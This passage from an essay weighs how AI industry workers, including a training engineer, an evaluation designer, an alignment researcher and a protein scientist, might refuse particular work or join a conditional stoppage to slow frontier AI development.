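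A reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and expected this one to fail because it was aimed at the government. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they give officials cover to act. The signers asked the government to create the means of slowing down and left their own daily work unchanged.

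### The five researchers and their own part

The engineer who speeds up training code has no separate sponsor to refuse, because the company pays for everything he does. He can decline a feature meant for one objectionable customer, as the nine Google engineers did, or a task that exists only for a run he opposes. But most of his work is on shared code, which both tests allow. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, described something close to this position when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", saying that he used to wish big training improvements were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder. The engineer could join a conditional stoppage more easily than he could keep a permanent rule, since he would only have to stay at home.

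The builder of practice tasks can often decide what to refuse based on who the customer is. If she works for an outside supplier, she knows which company is buying her tasks and can refuse to sell to it. If she works inside an AI company, she can ask which model a batch is for. But the company is likely to reuse her tasks on later models, so refusing to contribute to one training run may not keep her work out of the next.

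The evaluator contributes knowledge that a company may use to stop a release or to improve the model. He doesn't share the purpose of anyone who would misuse it, and Lepora and Goodin would blame him little for measuring a danger that others created. During a stoppage he could keep working if the signers counted his tests as safety work. He would be wise to ask them first, because a company trying to carry on without its researchers would value his results.

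The wording of the May proposal is almost no help to the alignment researcher, because her project is safety work that also advances capabilities. She could take leave with everyone else, or the signers could agree on a list of permitted projects before the stoppage began. Outside a stoppage, refusing to work for any frontier company would give her a clear line, but she would have to do her research without access to the strongest models.

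The protein scientist is in much the same position as the physicists of the 1980s. His grants and contracts name a sponsor, so he can turn down a military programme and continue the same research for a hospital or a drug company. He can also refuse a customer who won't explain what a design is for. But if he publishes the model's weights, anyone can use it without asking him, and his choice of sponsor no longer limits its use.
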